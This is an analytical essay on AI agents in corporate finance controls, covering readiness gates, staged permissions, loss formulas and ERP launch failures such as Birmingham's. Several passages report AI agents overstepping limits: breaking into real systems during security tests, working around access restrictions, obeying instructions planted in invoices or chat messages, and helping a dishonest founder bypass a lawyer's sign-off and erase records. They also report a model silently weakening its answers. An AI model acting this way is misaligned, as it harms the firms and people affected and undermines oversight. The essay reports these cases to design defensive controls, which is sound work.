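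InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA's 2026 guide on returns relies on the 2025 survey for its account of instability, and that DORA calls the guide's calculations a "high-uncertainty estimate", so the guide does not replace the survey. DX found that by mid-2026 AI wrote more than half of the code that teams merged. Because almost every developer now uses AI, a new survey would have to compare organisations that let agents act alone with those that don't, rather than users with non-users. It would also have to record the state of each organisation's controls before the agents started.

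## When agents create new weaknesses or repair old ones

Studies that compare strong and weak organisations look for damage that depends on existing weaknesses, but some damage may occur without them. An agent can cause a loss even in a company with clean records, narrow access rights and complete written procedures, and fixing weaknesses in those areas first would not prevent such a loss. Agents can also find and correct old defects, so a badly run organisation could end up with fewer than it had before.

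### Harm in a well-run organisation

An agent receives both its instructions and its information as text. If someone wrote on an invoice that payments to the supplier no longer need approval, a clerk would find it odd, but an agent might treat it as an instruction. This can happen even if the firm's supplier file is perfect. Planted chat messages misled most of the models in one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks. Narrow access rights don't prevent an agent from being misled, but they limit what it can then do.

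Agents also pursue tasks past the limits people set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. An ordinary control weakness therefore contributed to all four cases, as one did at PocketOS. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports other misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a breach outside the test environment.

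The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had no such fault in its set-up. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

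Those nine runs are better evidence of harm that comes from the agent itself. But open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's tests of this kind, so one could argue that the access was an existing but unrecognised weakness. Reason's worry about hindsight applies here too, because investigators who can define the old defect after the event can explain almost any loss as amplification.

The rates from these tests don't apply to an office, because the models ran without the safeguards in released versions and their task was to break into a system. Anthropic found the first three of its four cases in a search of about 141,000 test transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

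Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from more ordinary work in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

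Such behaviour can be rare and still matter at high volume. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). The digest does not count business tasks, but if the rate held for an agent that needs ten completions per invoice and handles 2,000 invoices a week, the agent would get around a restriction up to twice a week. Most of these cases would probably do no harm, but the firm would need a way to find the ones that did.

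Agents may also go along with a dishonest user. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a founder who was closing his company and wanted investors to accept a final payout that hid $35,000 he had paid himself. The company's lawyer had told him not to send the payout notice until she approved the figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent it anyway and later removed the payment from the records at his request. In another it refused, and in a third it sent the notice and then warned the investors not to rely on it.

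The founder's dishonesty and the sign-off that no software enforced were old weaknesses. However, segregation of duties works partly because a second person may refuse to take part, and the same model refused in one run but not in another. The case shows why a firm shouldn't count an agent as the second person, though it doesn't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were deliberately searching for them.

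### When the supplier changes the model

Most firms use another company's model. A firm could test its invoice agent in March and find in April that the agent behaves differently, even though nobody at the firm has changed anything. This makes it harder for auditors to rely on last year's test of an automated control, because the firm may be unable to tell whether the model has changed.

Fortune (2026) reported a case of this when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. On some requests, which Anthropic estimated would make up about 0.03% of traffic, the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Other restrictions, such as those on cybersecurity, openly sent the user to a less powerful model. Anthropic soon apologised and called the hidden restriction "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

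An invoice agent would probably never have triggered this restriction, but good records and narrow access rights would not have revealed it either. KPMG recommends checking agents' output against cases where the right answer is known. This could reveal many changes in behaviour, but it would probably have missed this one. If the affected requests were spread at random, a set of 200 test cases would have had about a 6% chance of including one.

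Companies that use agents built into a supplier's ERP system normally rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the supplier's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting. KPMG also warns that these reports may not cover risks specific to agents, and that customers may be unable to see or control how the supplier governs its model.

A change in an agent's behaviour can also start inside the firm. De Boer gives the example of a reporting agent whose instructions change from including every potentially material disclosure to keeping reports concise. The agent may then leave out borderline disclosures that the compliance team would have included. Poor control over system changes is an old weakness that appeared in Hermanson and colleagues' sample. But editing one sentence of ordinary English can now change how a system behaves, and the person editing it may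 not realise that the change needs testing and approval.

### Which of the new risks are new

The table splits each of KPMG's five potentially novel risks into the part that existed before agents and the part that agents add.

| KPMG's risk | Form it took before agents | What agents add |
|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned agents | Spreadsheets, scripts and accounts without an owner | Staff can create something that acts by itself |
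| Goal misalignment | Staff who game a target | Loopholes exploited with no personal gain to arouse suspicion |
| Cascading effects | One wrong ERP entry that reaches stock and payments | Agents that accept one another's wrong output |
| Systemic risks | Errors spreading between linked systems, shared accounts that hide who acted | Behaviour that shifts as agents adapt |
| Segregation of duties conflicts | One person with two incompatible jobs | One flaw in a shared model that affects every agent at once |

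Ungoverned agents and cascading effects are mostly old weaknesses. Goal misalignment and the shared model have the least precedent. The consultancy EY divides the risks differently in *How to control the three unique categories of agentic AI risk* (2026). One of its three categories is "amplification errors", in which existing problems multiply. If the problems already exist, only the size of the loss is new, and the organisation can reduce it by repairing them.

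A new weakness can cost a badly run firm more than a well-run one, because each firm's existing checks determine how many of the resulting errors are stopped. Suppose misleading text in incoming documents causes ten wrong payments a week at each of the two invoice firms, and each payment costs £500 if nobody stops it. The sound firm stops eight and loses £1,000. The weak firm stops five and loses £2,500. The extra £1,500 is amplification, because the weak firm's checks were already poor.

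The two firms would lose the same amount only if the errors got past good checks as easily as bad checks. De Boer describes a pricing agent that keeps approving discounts just below the limit that requires human approval. No single discount breaks a rule, so even a firm that checks every transaction perfectly would miss the pattern.

### Checking every transaction

Traditional audit tests cover a small sample of transactions because people don't have time to check them all. In the weak invoice firm, where 2% of invoices rely on a faulty supplier record, a random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of missing all the affected ones. In the sound firm, where the share is 0.2%, the chance is 95%.

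*Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes software that avoids this problem. It extracts the figures from every customer statement, reconciles them and passes discrepancies to an auditor. The paper argues that this full coverage significantly reduces audit risk. Checking every statement removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the software can still miss errors, and someone has to deal with the false alarms.

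Suppose the software checks all 2,000 of the weak firm's weekly invoices, finds 90% of the 40 faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise 134 alerts, of which 36 would be real. A reviewer spending six minutes on each would need more than 13 hours to check them. In the sound firm, the software would raise about 103 alerts, of which three or four would be real. Each hour of checking would therefore find many more errors in the weak firm, where about one alert in four is real, than in the sound firm, where about one in 29 is.

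Few organisations seem to be working this way yet. From the responses of about 3,900 audit and risk leaders at an April 2026 webcast, KPMG (2026) found that AI use in internal audit was still at an early stage.

### Microsoft's trials

There is better evidence on agents that find gaps in access controls. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that suggests changes to a company's login rules, such as which users a protection should cover. They randomly gave 79 of 162 freelance administrators access to the agent's suggestions. All 162 worked on a simulated small organisation and could use other tools, including other AI. The table shows average scores on the four tasks, where 1 is perfect.

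| Task | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find two overlapping policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find which standard protections are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the introduction of a new policy in phases | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Bring new users under existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The total score rose by 48%, and administrators with the agent needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. The researchers assigned the agent at random, so differences in how careful the administrators were can't easily explain these results.

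The largest gain was in finding missing protections, the task most relevant to latent defects. The score is high only if someone finds most of the gaps and raises few false alarms, so 0.46 with the agent still leaves plenty of room for error. The 0.15 without the agent may understate what people can do. Those participants spent only about four and a half minutes on the task, and Bono and colleagues note that people may give up quickly on a task they judge too difficult. A company's own administrator, who would have to deal with the consequences of any gaps, might have kept trying.

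*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a separate trial of analysts who sort through emails that staff have reported as possible fraud. Analysts with an agent were 77% more accurate and found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Part of this speed came from the agent moving suspicious emails to the front of the queue, which helps analysts find them sooner but doesn't necessarily help them find more overall.

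The analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. But agreeing with the agent when it marks a fraudulent email as harmless is more dangerous than accepting a false alarm. Microsoft sells both agents, and neither trial measured what happens when organisations use them for months.

### Accountants with AI

The fullest field evidence from accounting comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The software sorts transactions into accounts, summarises contracts and looks for anomalies under an accountant's supervision. This kind of assistant has less freedom than an agent that pays suppliers.

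Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, in about 14.1 days instead of 21.6, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). An earlier close makes a detective control more useful. If the firm compares supplier statements with its ledger when it closes the books, it learns of a payment to the wrong account a week sooner and has a better chance of getting the money back.

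AI use was also associated with 12% more accounts in the general ledger. Choi and Xie treat this added detail as better reporting quality, but more detailed books are not necessarily more accurate, because software can put a payment into a specific but wrong account.

Users supported 55% more clients a week, although CFO Brew (2025) notes that the number of different clients was not significantly higher, so they may have worked on the same clients more often. The share of their time spent on data entry was 8.5 percentage points lower, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and they spent more time on quality checks and talking to clients.

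The accounting firms in these comparisons chose to use AI rather than being assigned it at random. Choi and Xie acknowledged this when they registered the study as *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and they planned an experiment partly to address it. Nearly all the accountants in the survey were also customers of the company that supplied the software. In a pilot of the experiment, accountants randomly assigned AI assistance sorted transactions faster and more accurately than those without it, which makes it less likely that selection explains the field results.

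Research on whole companies has reached a similar conclusion. Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, found that public companies using automation in financial reporting had fewer material weaknesses. His definition of automation includes older software robots as well as AI. The result resembles Morris's finding on ERP, and in both cases the explanation may be that better-run companies are more likely to adopt the technology.

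Agents can also leave a fuller record than clerks do, because a firm can log every step an agent takes but rarely logs a clerk's phone call to the warehouse. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* lists what such a log should contain, including the model version, prompts, key inputs and outputs, and approvals. An auditor could then see which model made a payment and who approved it, but De Boer warns that the auditor may still not be able to tell from the log why the agent made a decision.

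### Who gets the gains

After an agent finds a defect, somebody still has to decide, for example, which of two supplier records is correct or whether a manager still needs an old access right. If nobody owns the supplier file, the organisation may receive an excellent list of the file's faults and do nothing with it.

But weak organisations also have more to repair. Suppose an agent searches both invoice firms' supplier files and finds 40 faulty records in the weak firm and four in the sound one. If the sound firm corrects all four, the weak firm needs to correct only five of its 40 to gain more.

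At some organisations, such as Birmingham's council, a better tool for finding errors would have lengthened an already long backlog of known errors.

Choi and Xie's results suggest that skill matters as well as ownership. Their software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion. According to Stanford GSB, Choi's business school, senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept the suggestion. Experienced accountants also used AI more for simple sorting and less for accruals, which require judgement about costs incurred but not yet paid.

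CFO Dive also quotes the researchers as saying that some novices may have the opposite problem and use too little of what the software offers. Either habit reduces what they gain from it. Similarly, at company level, *AI capability and internal control effectiveness* found that firms investing more in AI reported fewer material weaknesses, but that this benefit depended on their managers' ability to get value from AI. DORA's survey and Heese and Pacelli's study of ERP sites also found that less prepared organisations missed out on benefits.

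Weak organisations may gain most from agents if they are weak because they lack resources. The companies in Ge and McVay's sample mostly blamed their weaknesses on a shortage of accounting resources. If a small company's only accountant never has time to reconcile the bank account, an extra three and a half hours a week could turn a missing control into a working one. The same hours might make little difference to a large finance department.

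Choi and Xie studied small and mid-sized companies, where such shortages are common, and found substantial average gains. But every company in their data had an accountant using the software, so the study can't show what happens in a company with nobody qualified to question the software's suggestions.

Microsoft's access trial also offers some support, because the agent helped most on the task that people did worst without it. However, this compares different tasks, whereas a weak organisation has weaker people or procedures for the same task. Experience affected only one of the measures of speed and accuracy, but just 33 of the 162 administrators had three years' experience or less. Bono and colleagues tested whether experience changed the scores, not whether the agent helped inexperienced people more.

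Whether weak or strong firms gain more from agents may depend on the kind of repair. An agent can do most of the work of sorting transactions or matching invoices to deliveries, so an understaffed firm could gain a great deal. Removing an access right or merging two supplier records usually needs a decision from someone who knows the business, which gives better-run firms the advantage. None of these studies compared the two kinds of repair in weak and strong firms.

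*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing which companies lose from using AI. It compares AI investment with the risk of an internal control deficiency across 41,725 annual observations of listed Chinese companies, measuring investment from the assets reported in the notes to their accounts. The relationship was U-shaped. Companies with some AI investment had a lower risk than those with very little, but beyond a turning point more investment went with a higher risk.

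The rise was smaller in technology companies, companies with a chief information officer, and companies that received more attention than usual from their external auditors. Morris and Ashraf did not test for this kind of interaction effect on harm. The pattern fits the idea that companies with somebody in charge of technology can take on more AI before their controls suffer.

The audit result is surprising because auditors who look harder usually find more deficiencies. The auditors' scrutiny may have prevented new problems, or they may have already found the old ones, leaving fewer to discover when the company invested more in AI.

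The causation could also be reversed, since companies with poor controls may buy more AI to fix them. Ma and colleagues addressed this by using the AI investment of a company's peers to predict its own, because one company's control problems are unlikely to affect what its peers spend. This method works only if whatever leads the peers to invest, such as a new regulation, doesn't also directly affect the company's controls.

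Spending on AI software is also only an indirect measure of what agents do. A company could invest heavily in forecasting tools and never give an agent access to its payments. Having a chief information officer shows that somebody is responsible for technology, but it is little evidence of whether the supplier file was accurate or access rights were narrow before the company adopted AI.

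## What a readiness gate should test, and whether gates work

A readiness gate is a set of conditions an organisation must show it meets before a system goes live or gains more power to act. For an invoice agent, one condition might be a maximum error rate in the supplier file. The company can check the file's accuracy beforehand, which researchers studying AI spending from outside can't do.

ERP projects usually have one large gate, the decision to go live. An AI agent needs a different kind of gate, because some of the preconditions for an ERP system matter less for an agent and others matter more.

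### From one big launch to many small ones

| | ERP system | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of commitment | Often a whole organisation at once, at a cost of millions | Can start with one task and a few suppliers |
| Reversibility | Very hard once the old system is off | Easy to switch off if people can still do the work, but some payments never come back |
| Predictability | The same entry gives the same result | The same invoice may get different treatment |
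| Speed of change | Planned releases | The model, instructions or data can change on any day |

Being able to start small is an advantage. Birmingham moved finance, purchasing, HR and payroll together, so all of its records had to be good enough on the same day. A firm with a poor supplier file could let an agent pay only the 50 suppliers whose bank details somebody has just confirmed. It would need to be ready only for that task, and could fix the rest of the file later.

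A firm can switch off an AI agent in a minute, but this is less of an advantage than it looks if nobody is left to do the work. Canada cut its pay advisers before the Phoenix pay system had proved itself. A firm that moves all its invoice clerks to other work has done much the same, and could have nobody to pay its suppliers if it switched the agent off.

A single test proves less about an agent than about software that behaves predictably. Uniqus Consultech lists four assumptions behind traditional controls that agents undermine: a person makes each judgement, access roles keep duties apart, systems follow set logic, and changes arrive in managed releases. An ERP system that handles a test invoice correctly will keep doing so until somebody changes the software. But if an agent mishandles a certain kind of invoice one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The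 tester would have to run that invoice 22 times for a 90% chance of seeing the agent fail.

East Sussex's Oracle system gets an update every quarter, so its staff know when to test again. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the layout of the data and the documents it searches, and several of these can change without a release. An agent therefore has to pass its readiness gate again after each of these changes, whereas an ERP project can pass once.

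Some of the ERP preconditions apply to agents with little change. Training still matters, although the people who most need it are now the reviewers. Honest reporting matters as much as before, because a failed test is useless if nobody dares to show it to the person who can stop the launch. Heavy software modification is less of a worry, since a firm can often write an exception into an agent's instructions without changing code, but somebody still has to keep those exceptions up to date.

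Accurate data came last in the ERP ranking for lack of evidence, but for agents it has the strongest evidence, which comes from the experiments with planted records.

### Seven conditions and how to test them

The table below grades the evidence that each weakness is dangerous. "Good" means that experiments with agents show the weakness leading to errors. "Fair" means documented incidents, or experiments on a related task. "Thin" means mostly expert advice and reasoning. The grades don't show that passing the test prevents losses.

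| Condition | Test before the agent may act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Draw supplier records at random and confirm each with the supplier. The error rate is no higher than the one used to set the agent's limit. | Good |
| Access | Sign in with the agent's account and try every action it should not be able to take. Every attempt fails. | Fair |
| Owner | Name one person for the agent and one for each system it changes. Each settles a disputed record within two working days. | Thin |
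| Documented process | Give someone from another team the written procedure and 100 old cases, including odd ones. Their decisions match the experienced clerks'. | Thin |
| Review capacity | Plant known errors in the queue at the planned volume. Reviewers catch the assumed share and no backlog builds up. | Fair |
| Logging | Pick 20 of the agent's actions. An outsider can identify the records, instructions, model version and approver behind each. | Thin |
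| Off switch | Stop the agent without warning on a working day. It stops within the agreed time, and staff finish the day's invoices by hand. | Thin |

The data test has to cover more than the ERP system, because agents often work from copies, such as a data warehouse or a search index, which can be wrong even when the original is right. Uniqus Consultech recommends comparing record counts and totals between each source and its copy, and setting rules for how often the copy refreshes.

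The access test should include indirect routes. Uniqus Consultech names three fraud risks, all of which existed before agents. One is any path, direct or indirect, by which an agent could change a supplier's bank details, which is what email fraudsters usually want. The others are instructions hidden in incoming documents and a stream of credit notes or write-offs that the agent proposes faster than anyone can examine them. The test is also worth repeating because access tends to grow. KPMG suggests asking whether anyone periodically reviews an agent's privileged access.

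The evidence for requiring documented processes is graded thin because the examples of agents mishandling unwritten exceptions are mostly invented to illustrate the problem. The case for an off switch rests on surveys showing that few organisations test one, and none of them measured how much a tested switch saves. Both checks take little effort, though, so thin evidence is a reasonable basis for stopping an agent for an afternoon to test the switch.

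A certificate from the agent's supplier can't replace these tests. KPMG warns that such certificates generally don't address the specific risks that matter for financial reporting, though they may help with assessing the supplier's governance.

Access, ownership and the off switch should each be pass or fail. If a firm added all seven results into a single score, excellent logging could make up for an agent that can create its own suppliers, even though logs only let the firm trace payments afterwards. Data and review capacity can be scored together, because better performance on one can offset the other.

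### How many invoices the agent may handle

Rearranging the loss model gives the number of invoices a week that keeps the expected loss within a chosen amount:

most invoices per week = tolerated weekly loss ÷ (defect rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost per uncaught error)

Suppose a firm will accept an expected loss of £1,000 a week and each uncaught error costs £500. If 2% of invoices rely on a faulty record and half of the errors are caught, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × £500, or £5 an invoice, so the agent may handle up to 200 invoices a week. If 0.2% rely on a faulty record and 90% of the errors are caught, the expected loss is 10p an invoice and the limit rises to 10,000.

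| Defect rate | Catch rate | Expected loss per invoice | Invoices allowed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | £5.00 | 200 |
| 2% | 90% | £1.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | £0.50 | 2,000 |
| 0.2% | 90% | £0.10 | 10,000 |

Cleaning the supplier file raises the limit tenfold and better checking raises it fivefold, whichever the firm does first. A firm that has to choose between them can compare their costs.

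The firm should base the tolerated loss on what the agent saves, rather than choose a round number. The clerk in the original example lost £200 on 200 invoices a week. An agent at its limit of 200 invoices loses £1,000, so the firm should accept the extra £800 only if the agent saves more than that.

The firm also has to measure the rates, and small samples are misleading. If a check of 200 supplier records finds no faults, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that it is below 0.2%, the firm would need around 1,500 records without a fault. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 planted errors have a measured catch rate of 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be 79%, which would lower the invoice limit from 10,000 to about 4,700. A cautious firm would set the limit from the pessimistic end of each range and raise it as results accumulate.

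The £1,000 is also an average. At the limit, the firm should expect two uncaught errors a week, but if errors occur independently, about one week in seven will have four or more. Six or more would happen by chance in only about one week in 60, so it is sensible to pause the agent and test the data again if a week's errors reach six. The firm may not hear about an error until a supplier complains weeks later, which is another reason to keep planting errors after launch.

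Averages can also hide rare, expensive mistakes. An average cost of £500 per error might combine many small corrections with an occasional fake invoice for £80,000. A cap on payment size can protect a firm from a single payment like that, which the formula can't do.

### Permission in stages

An agent's power can grow in four steps, with a test before each.

With read-only access, the agent can see invoices and supplier records but can't change anything. It can already be useful, for example by listing suppliers that share a bank account. The main danger is that it shows people information they should not have, so its read access needs limits too.

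**Draft.** The agent proposes payments while clerks work as before, without seeing its proposals. Consultants call this shadow operation. When a clerk and the agent disagree, either the agent is wrong or the clerk is following a rule that nobody wrote down. These disagreements would reveal that the pump supplier always bills installation separately, before the missing rule caused a loss.

Four weeks at 200 invoices a week produce 800 comparisons. In the weak firm, about 16 of them would involve a faulty record, enough to give a rough idea of the agent's catch rate. The sound firm would see only one or two, so it has to plant errors to estimate that rate.

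**Act with approval.** The agent prepares each payment and a person releases it. If a reviewer can properly check 50 invoices a day, or 250 a week, then 2,000 invoices a week would need eight reviewers and the agent would save little. It is better to move the safest invoices to the next stage and keep the reviewers' time for the rest.

**Act within limits.** The agent pays without asking, but only within limits that the payment software enforces. For example, it might pay only known suppliers whose bank details haven't changed for 90 days, up to £1,000 a payment and £10,000 a day. Whatever the agent misreads, it can't lose more than £10,000 in a day. Anything outside the limits goes back to a person.

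If the supplier replaces the model or someone edits the instructions, the agent should go back to drafting until it passes the tests again. Permission should also apply to a specific task, not to the agent as a whole, since an agent that matches invoices well may be bad at writing off debts.

Agents are easier to roll out in stages than East Sussex's ERP system was, because moving an agent to the next stage only requires changing its access rights.

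### What official guidance asks for

COSO published its guidance on generative AI in February 2026. According to Uniqus Consultech, it sets out six steps to repeat as an organisation adds agents: establish governance, list the uses of AI, assess the risks, design controls, put them into practice, and monitor. It also sorts uses into eight types by what the AI does, from reading documents to coordinating other agents. Sorting by use suits a gate because the same product can be ready to read invoices but not to post payments.

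Not every tool needs this treatment. On Uniqus Consultech's reading, an agent belongs inside a company's financial controls if it does any of the following:

- carries out or supports a control, or produces information that a control relies on;
- starts, authorises or records a transaction;
- changes reference data such as supplier records;
- could affect a significant account or disclosure.

An assistant that edits the staff newsletter stays outside. One that updates suppliers' addresses is inside, even if it never pays anybody.

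A NIST concept paper published for comment in February 2026 proposes a project to show how organisations can identify agents, decide what each may do and record its actions. The paper supports the access and logging conditions in the table, but imposes no requirements.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closest to staged permission. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and testing, and help users act responsibly. It also recommends a gradual rollout. Like COSO's guidance, it is voluntary.

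None of the three sets a pass mark. An organisation that follows them all will know to test its data and its reviewers, but it still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

### Birmingham's second launch

Birmingham's relaunch of its Oracle system shows a gate holding.

The income management system, which matches the council's payments with its bank records, had to pass 95% of its test cases with no severe defects. In September 2025 it passed 73.3% and had ten severe defects, according to the Slashdot reader whoever57, who quoted The Register in *Disastrous Oracle Implementation At Europe's Largest City Council*. The council postponed the system's launch. By March 2026 the government's commissioners had recognised its successful introduction, Brock (2026) reported in *Councillor slams 'lack of respect' over delay*.

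The main system was due to go live in April 2026. In January the council moved the date to July, with a possible slip to September. Saima Suleman, a cabinet member, later said the decision rested on "evidence of readiness, not optimism or momentum". Thomas Foster of Grant Thornton told the audit committee that the delay reflected how much complex work remained. He also said lowering governance standards was a greater risk than the cost and embarrassment of a further delay, Computer Weekly reported. The programme team had set thresholds for defects so it could tell a broken system from a rush of users wanting help.

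The council then stopped routine payments from 20 July to 18 August while it switched systems. Birmingham City Council's *What's New Bulletin 307* (2026) told care homes on automatic payment that they would be paid early, and gave providers a contact in case they ran short of money. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) says the rebuilt system went live in August with no "showstopper" faults, citing papers that the programme director gave the audit committee in November.

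The two attempts have cost £128.1m so far. The forecast of £144m runs to 2027/28. The council's finance director told the cabinet that it includes the original project, support for the live system and the relaunch.

None of these totals isolates the cost of the delay. The government's Contracts Finder (2026) lists one part of it, a £96,910 contract for replanning the budgeting software to July. The rest can be roughly estimated. If manual work still cost the £250,000 a month reported in 2024, the four months from April to August would come to £1m. More than 100 full-time employees worked on the programme, and at an assumed £5,000 a month each they would add £2m. The total is about £3m, or just over 2% of the total spending.

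The evidence that the relaunch succeeded is limited. The report of no serious faults comes from the person in charge of the programme. The system has been running for only about three months and hasn't yet been through a year-end. The council also left schools out of the rebuild, so it was a smaller job than the first. Nobody can know what would have happened in April 2026.

Delay alone can't explain the difference, because the 2022 launch was 14 months late as well. The relaunch had numerical tests and a cleansing of the carried-over balances, which The Stack reported. It also had commissioners, auditors and reporters watching, which most organisations installing an invoice agent won't have.

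The council still reported good news faster than test results. *Whistleblowers* (Haynes, 2025) reports that a cabinet report in September 2025 said the relaunch was on target with no major hold-ups. Insiders then told the Birmingham Post about a problem with the income system, and the council confirmed it. On 1 December, the month before the postponement, the council's leader said Oracle was "on track to meet key deadlines" (Birmingham City Council, 2025).

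### When managers override the gate

Birmingham's 2022 launch also had a gate, and the steering committee let the system through. The people who decide whether a system passes may have already promised a launch date, and in an agent project they will also be under pressure to deliver promised savings.

Some remedies are organisational. The firm can write down the pass marks before anyone sees the results, give the decision to someone who doesn't run the project, and record the name and reasons of anyone who overrides a failed test. It can also make overrides expire after a fortnight, so that they don't become permanent unnoticed.

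With agents, the access setting itself can be the gate, a further protection that an ERP launch did not offer. If the finance system grants payment rights only when the test results are on file, a manager in a hurry has to change the system's permissions to skip the tests, which takes another person's help and leaves a record. This is still possible, but harder than approving an item in a meeting without scrutiny.

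### Paper checks and small trials

A completed checklist can still be wrong. In October 2022 Birmingham's council signed certificates saying that two suppliers had finished their work, despite "a large volume of issues", according to the Birmingham Mail's account of the audit. When the council later challenged the work, one of the suppliers, Evosys, produced the signed paperwork, Novaknown reports, so the sign-off gave the supplier a defence instead of protecting the council.

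Trial runs can reveal problems that a form would miss. In 2022 Vale of Glamorgan Council found serious problems when it practised moving its data to a new system and ran payroll on the old and new systems in parallel. It also found a flaw in how the new system handled absences. The council postponed the launch and kept paying staff from the old system. Some of the problems came from too little input at the design stage, which a form asking whether the design was complete would probably have missed.

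Most of the tests in the table are therefore trials, in which somebody tries the forbidden action or stops the agent. But small trials, like small audit samples, usually miss rare defects, so testers also need to plant errors and check the records directly.

The gate can also continue after launch. East Sussex County Council rated its programme green for technical and organisational readiness, but its internal auditors still had to complete full audits of key areas before the project team could end its intensive support.

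### The cost of waiting

Costa argues that if organisations fail with AI because they can't connect it to their work, and not because models are too weak, then "patience is the most expensive option available". He says early movers build skills that latecomers can't easily buy. He offers no outcome data for this, and his remedy is largely to repair what a gate tests. His argument is therefore a stronger case against idle waiting than against repairs.

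The agent left the sound invoice firm £4,020 a week better off and the weak one £4,800 a week worse off. If a gate holds both back for eight weeks, the sound firm gives up about £32,000 and gains nothing, because it did not need the delay. The weak firm avoids a loss of about £38,000, and if it uses the time to clean its supplier file, it can then expect the sound firm's gains.

A slow gate therefore holds back the organisations that least need one, so the gate should be quick to pass. A firm in good order could complete most of the seven tests in a week or two. It can begin the read and draft stages on the first day, since neither lets the agent pay anyone. Very small firms may need even less testing. Costa thinks the obstacles are materially lower where data are simple and few rules apply.

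### Staff who go round it

If the approved agent takes months to arrive, some staff will use whatever AI tools they can find. Costa cites research in which a majority of companies' connections to generative AI tools lacked single sign-on, the central login that lets an IT department see and control who uses what. That shows how much AI use happens outside normal controls, but it doesn't show that strict gates caused this, since organisations with no gate may have just as much.

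The risk is still worth planning for, because an unapproved agent has passed no tests and may run on a clerk's own login. A ban is hard to enforce when the tool is a browser extension. Offering a read-only agent early gives staff something useful while the tests for payment rights continue. KPMG also suggests keeping an inventory of the software that lets staff build agents, which is shorter than a list of the agents themselves and easier to keep current.

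The finance system can require a second person to authorise payments, no matter who or what requests them. A clerk's home-made agent is then subject to the same check as the clerk.

### What a fair comparison would need

Evidence that a weakness is dangerous doesn't show that a gate testing for it reduces losses. Neither the large ERP studies nor the measurements by DORA and Faros AI compared organisations with and without gates. Birmingham's two launches allow a before-and-after comparison, but its budget, suppliers, scope and level of scrutiny all changed between them.

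Simply comparing firms with and without gates would mislead, because careful firms are more likely to have gates, just as better-run firms may be more likely to adopt ERP.

A numerical pass mark can avoid this problem. Suppose a retailer with 400 shops lets an ordering agent act in every shop whose stock records are at least 95% accurate. Shops at 94.8% and 95.2% are practically the same, but the first has to wait while the second starts at once. If shops just below the mark do better over the following months than those just above it, waiting was worthwhile at that level of accuracy. If they do worse, the mark is too high. The comparison only works if there are enough shops near the mark and managers haven't nudged a 94.8% up to 95%.
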